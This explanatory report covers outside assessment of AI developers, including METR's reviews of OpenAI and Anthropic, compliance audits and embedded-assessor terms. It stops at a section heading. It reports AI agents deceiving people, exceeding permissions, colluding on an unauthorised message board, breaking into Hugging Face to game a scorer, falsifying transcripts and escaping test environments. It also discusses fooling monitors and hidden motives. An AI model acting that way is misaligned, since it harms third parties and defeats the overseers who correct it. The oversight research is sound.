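### When outsiders review a test instead of running it

In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests, and outsiders judge whether the method and evidence support the conclusion. This makes sense when outsiders cannot run a good enough test themselves.

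In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. People can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and OpenAI cannot monitor them or take the model back. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI says this took infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. An outsider with less of both would probably have produced a less dangerous version and underestimated the risk.

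Reviewers see only the tests that the developer chose to run and usually have to trust the reported results, so they can catch a bad argument more easily than a false number.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR reviewed whether a malicious person could retrain gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High", a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that improved the tests or added new ones, and that would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. OpenAI also assumed an attacker with limited resources, which excluded, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then published its own version.

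OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers a draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a later model's ProtocolQA score could determine whether OpenAI rated that model High.

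| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Corrected a version that overstated performance and retested all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computing power at the time of answering | Published this for one test |
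| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined the attacker in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered the last recommendation in the table only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. OpenAI explained in the model's system card why it declined the rest.

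OpenAI told METR that it rates models through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR asked again after OpenAI published its paper, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had set them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. A year later, OpenAI published numerical thresholds for several biology tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

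METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions. But the passage was about OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, so readers lost information about the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

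### The 2025 sabotage report

A risk report gives reviewers a whole argument to examine. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for requirements that might later be added under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

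The report covers nine ways Claude Opus 4 could do such damage, including poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company. Its conclusion about all nine is based on three claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of a parallel review by an Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

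A company can evidently be wrong about its own training without meaning to mislead anyone. Anthropic completed an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI answered for GPT-5, and indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more about the problem.

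METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. That estimate was part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

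METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, and that each of the nine routes contributed little to it. It mainly disagreed about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model would need a strategy to hide a deceptive motive, and that Opus 4 was unlikely to devise one without reasoning in words that monitors could see. METR replied that hiding a motive might not take a strategy, because training could make the model disposed not to mention it. Opus 4 might also have learned to recognise tests without saying so, in which case its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence. METR still considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

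METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions. METR thought that without any precautions, even current models might conceivably succeed.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of which were not in the draft, so the two sides had settled more issues than the difference in totals suggests.

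Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified, either because the details could help people misuse AI or because they were commercially sensitive. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about differences in ability between its models, and Anthropic added some of this information. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR's review gives members of the public who trust METR some assurance that the redactions did not conceal a weak argument.

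### The risk reports of 2026

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews in March 2026. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the earlier version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved some parts. METR also repeated its concern about models recognising tests.

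METR was much more critical of one section of Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. It also cited its own research showing that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. In its 2025 trial, for example, programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR objected that, in its wider argument, Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research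 before fully automating it.

With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. By May, METR also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. But Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so some of this evidence came from waiting to see what happened. Waiting would be a dangerous way to confirm a risk assessment of a more capable model.

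Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. In that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have had a harder time telling what Anthropic had got wrong on its own.

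METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated-research section on 5 November.

Assessing chemical and biological weapons risks requires different expertise. SecureBio, which has published a pilot review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, has described a form of review in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind a risk rating, gets answers to follow-up questions, and then publishes its own conclusion. Such a review would have been useful for Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic based its conclusion about novel weapons mainly on the opinions of expert red-teamers. A reviewer could have read the experts' full comments and judged whether they justified the conclusion.

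SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, but METR, which now has access similar to an employee's, does not. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after this review.

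### Checking whether a company followed its own framework

A developer can assess risk well and still break its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer has followed its safety framework. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

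The reviewer first has to turn the framework's promises into something they can check. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The reviewer could grade that promise directly, which takes little effort but depends heavily on opinion.

Alternatively, the company could break the promise down into controls, which are specific measures such as appointing two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of them. This makes each check clearer, but the sample can miss faults. If five of a company's 50 controls are not working and the reviewer tests ten, there is about a 31% chance that the sample will include none of the five.

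Homewood and colleagues also suggest grading how well developed each process is, from one to five. A company that promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous, for example, would be at level one if it did little or no forecasting. To reach level three, often the target, it would have to forecast consistently and use the forecasts in its decisions. Grading this way encourages steady improvement but costs a lot to set up.

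The choice of evidence also matters. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protections, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, which the table applies to a gap of this sort.

| Evidence | Examples | What a reviewer might learn about the filters |
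|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts, board minutes | Whether the company promised filters and who was responsible for them |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | How staff were supposed to apply the filters and who could approve exceptions |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, following a task from start to finish | Whether staff treated contractors' chats differently in practice |
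| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the filters actually ran |

If nobody at the company had noticed the gap, a reviewer would probably need technical evidence to find it, and this is some of the most sensitive evidence. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who identified a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of Capital One, a bank. They recommend recording which files reviewers open, dividing duties among reviewers, and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room.

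Some promises are too vague for anyone to check. In 2025, Anthropic's framework said the company "may" ask outside experts for their views before making final decisions about a model's abilities and safeguards, so it would have complied whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies state the conditions under which they must consult experts, and that reviewers list the promises that need clarifying.

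Even a promise about a measurable quantity can be disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR later investigated from inside the company and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with some uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared these findings with Anthropic's framework and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic could answer that AI caused only part of the doubling, or that the doubling had not lasted long enough. A compliance reviewer could settle this only if the company had defined its terms before the results came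 in.

Few organisations have all the skills for such a review. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but they know little about the most advanced AI. METR and Apollo Research know a great deal about advanced AI but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation for more ambitious reviews. METR is among the authors' affiliations, so they are partly recommending their own field.

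Reviewers also depend on what employees will tell them. Some tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior managers, while others keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or stand to gain financially from a release. Anonymous surveys and private interviews could help, although METR held only one interview at Anthropic in about two months, which suggests that arranging enough interviews takes time.

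After the review, the company has to decide what to publish. Nuclear plant operators sometimes announce that the World Association of Nuclear Operators has reviewed a plant but keep the findings confidential. Staff may speak more freely when the findings are confidential, but the public learns almost nothing about whether the plant passed. The most thorough option Homewood and colleagues describe is to publish a summary and give detailed results to selected outsiders, such as government bodies.

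### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows them.

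The auditor checks, among other things, that the company has an AI policy backed by senior managers, clear responsibilities, and a method for assessing risks and effects on people. The company must also audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft had all announced certificates by mid-2025, with Amazon's and Microsoft's covering particular services.

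The standard requires a company to assess risk but lets it decide how much risk to accept. It does not limit a model's capabilities or require the auditor to test for dangerous ones. A company that makes a spam filter and one whose model could help someone build a weapon could both meet the standard. According to Homewood and colleagues, the specialist firms that audit companies against such standards mostly have experience with applications built on other developers' models, and may be less able to judge the most advanced systems.

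A compliance review is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it checks whether a developer has kept its promises about specific dangers, but it would not replace a review of the evidence. An ISO auditor could reasonably accept Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as proof that the company assesses its risks, and a compliance reviewer could accept it as proof that the company had published the report it promised. METR found the survey's flaws by examining whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

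## Assessing a whole company from the inside

Outsiders who review a risk report start from an argument the developer chose to make. During 2026, some assessors began asking their own questions instead, drawing on a company's unreleased models, internal records and staff to look for answers. METR first tried this at four companies at once, later investigated an incident at OpenAI, and has had its own people working inside Anthropic since October.

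### METR's pilot at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing about it or permitting it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the work proceeded:

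1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report about all four and sent them a draft a week before publication.

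METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at intervals, without waiting for a model's release. By then, staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used the companies' accounts of their agents' work, six benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

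To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The evidence on opportunity included an early experiment with embedding. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to evade the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very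 hard for these models.

METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

### What the companies could keep out

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still influence it in other ways, which METR openly acknowledges.

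Any company could have withdrawn silently until it approved the release of its information. None of the four did, but readers cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and left.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR opens its reports with a statement on whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. In the pilot, it marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

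METR itself held back some criticism. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this affected how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one is unflattering to everyone. Its concessions matter more to readers who want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring, because METR avoided publishing information that would identify it. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account, and it wants later assessments to have clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

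### Investigating an incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, less than two months after METR published its findings, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

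Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did this work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had put the data together and then to give them fuller records, after they had pointed out gaps. They spent six days there in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

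Their evidence was mainly more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing what one agent did and how it reasoned. If the three had spent eight hours a day on site only reading transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

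The agents had also falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent coordinated much of the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

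The investigators also corrected an earlier explanation. In July, The Decoder said OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Better protection of the solutions would not have removed that motive.

OpenAI decided the investigation's scope and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI's own account covers the whole episode of about two months, but in less depth. The investigators did not see that account before publication or check its claims.

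OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the findings contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, but that they stand by their conclusions.

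METR has proposed that companies keep a log of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR wants investigators to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI had plenty of transcripts and could question staff, but they did not have the earlier training incidents, so they were less likely to find out how the agents came to behave this way. METR has since begun investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems.

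### The pledges of September 2026

The three investigators at OpenAI were visitors with a fixed set of questions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which every leading developer would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other companies did.

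OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

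The companies and the assessors then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model is commercially valuable information, but an assessor may need to know it to judge how fast the company is progressing. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

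### How the two programmes differ

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff had begun working inside the company. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is also working with Anthropic. Anthropic said in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

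OpenAI built its programme around separate questions instead of tiers. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

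The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two most detailed sets of terms at OpenAI. Reuters reported most of METR's terms. Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give Apollo's terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
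|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
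| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Talking to staff | Assessors can speak with staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others once Apollo has involved OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
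| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo learns from staff | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

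METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will help OpenAI watch and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and Goodfire's role seems closer to consultancy than assessment.

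Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture, a model's basic design, could matter. In the pilot, METR used information about architecture to establish that none of the four companies' best models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That was part of its case that monitors would probably work. If a future Claude model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR would need to know, and it might have to rely on a statement from Anthropic that it could not check.

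### How much OpenAI can withhold

Under the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described, OpenAI has no general veto over conclusions, but it has several narrower powers that could keep important findings from the public.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it. Readers would still have to take the conclusion on trust, but this is better than METR's pilot, where they could not tell that some material had been redacted.

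The rule on conversations is more unusual. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had cut a safety test short, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from records. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a mistaken or malicious employee, but it also gives the company control over the information that staff are least likely to have written down. Some staff may hesitate to talk at all. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October and that two of them attribute this to their contact with assessors, which OpenAI disputes.

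Transluce faces the broadest restriction. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of these internal models. If Transluce had found warning signs in it under these terms, it could not have published them.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will see them. It can also take disputes directly to the committee. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, so readers will know what it wanted to examine but could not.

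### Whether six people can cover a company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. METR's team has to read a huge volume of internal documents and design its own tests, so Krell expects it to spend most of its capacity just keeping up. He would still rather have six assessors than none, and thinks Anthropic should add more as its models become more capable.

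Six people cannot check everything at Anthropic, and any claim that METR has audited the whole company would be misleading. Even so, six full-time assessors could do much more than METR has managed before. The three investigators at OpenAI had about 18 working days on site between them, while a team of six would have about 500 in four months.

A small team can also find important things if it chooses where to look. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the document. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested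 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so a reviewer who checked only whether the statement was true would probably have approved it. METR could show how close the estimate was to the threshold because it had seen the number. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. That is a fair description of this sort of assessment, though the public had even less in August.

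Gyges raises a different objection, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism. If METR lost access, it could still publish what it had already found, but it could not keep watching or make Anthropic change anything. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough, given its staff's social ties to people at AI companies.

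### OpenAI's access and Altman's pledge

Altman pledged employee-level access, but OpenAI's programme does not provide it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that assessors should ideally have access to code (including training code) and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

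HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to interview staff. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. An assessor who sees only approved documents and people may never learn which questions to ask.

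OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

Starting with narrow questions has some merit. Apollo has four months to test four specific claims, which may produce clearer results than giving six people broad access to the company. OpenAI also has reason to be careful about security after the events of July. But these would be reasons to make a different pledge from Altman's, and Anthropic had already given six outsiders much broader access a month earlier. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme and approves of the assessors, thinks it plausibly satisfies the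 voluntary accord OpenAI signed at the White House, but not Altman's promise.

Transluce's six-week first phase should end in mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment that gives Transluce broader and deeper access. If OpenAI provides that access, the first phase will look more like a cautious start than a retreat.

### Other developers

Anthropic has been talking to several more organisations about assessing it, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked. Unlike the specialist assessors, Hugging Face would bring the experience of having been harmed by another developer's failure.

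Developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly worked with outsiders through periodic assessments like those METR piloted. METR now lists Amazon among the companies piloting them, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, and tentatively planned to run the process again in late 2026. In the first round, the companies supplied most of the information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR could test the models directly, but it had no staff at Google or Meta who could check the companies' answers against internal records.

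## Designing an assessment and stating how far to trust it

An assessor with full access to a company can still ask a vague question, read unrepresentative records, or draw a conclusion that the records do not support. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarises the problem fairly. Access lets an assessor gather evidence, but someone must first decide what the evidence is meant to prove and how much would be enough.

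### From a claim to the access it needs

An assessor can plan the work in six steps: state the claim, list what could make it false, choose the evidence, obtain the access it requires, fix the method and criterion in advance, and state when the conclusion expires. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design for work inside companies, in which assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims.

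The claim that a company followed its release procedure for a new model is too vague to check until the assessor establishes which version of the procedure applied, which saved copy of the model the company released, and when. The procedure might, for example, require the company to run 40 safety tests on the final model, have a safety team review the results, and get a named executive's approval before any customer uses the model. The assessor can then list the ways the claim could be false and work out how to check for each.

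| What could make the claim false | Evidence that would show it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped a test or ran it on an earlier version | Test logs that identify the version | Logs, and a way to match the tested model to the released one |
| The company misreported some results | The assessor's own repeat of the tests | The model, the questions and the scoring rules |
| The safety team approved results it had not studied | Review comments and private interviews | Internal messages and staff |
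| The executive approved the release late, or allowed an exception | Dated approvals and a record of exceptions | Decision records |
| Some customers received the model early | Records of who could use it and when | Deployment records |

Checking the claims in the table doesn't require the model's weights, though checking other claims might. Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors need deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model that can recognise a test may behave well only while being tested. An assessor who asks only for what the claim requires can justify each request more easily. If the company still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the assessor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

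Working from a claim also makes it easier to notice when the evidence supports only a weaker one. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask exactly what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose scores people often use to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

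Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, imagines a biology paper reporting that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, a signed approval form shows that an executive signed, but not that they read the test results.

### Fixing the criterion before seeing the results

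An assessor should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards. For example, if an executive's approval of a release is dated two days after the release, the company may say that everyone had agreed informally beforehand. That might be true, but the assessor should already have decided whether informal agreement is enough.

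Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, the scientific practice of writing down questions, measurements and criteria for success before there are results. For the release procedure, the assessor could state in advance that the claim fails if the company skipped any required test or gave any customer access before the approval.

Repeated tests need a tolerance for chance differences in scores. If the company reported 60% on a 200-question test and the assessor gets 57%, chance could easily explain the difference. The assessor might treat a result as misreported only if the gap is larger than chance would normally produce, or if the logs don't match the published figure.

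A fixed plan can also keep assessors from pursuing important problems that emerge only once the work has started, such as the gaps METR and Redwood found in the records OpenAI first gave them about the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry. Assessors can do this and still pre-register a plan if they tell readers which checks were in the original plan and which came later.

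### How much a sample can miss

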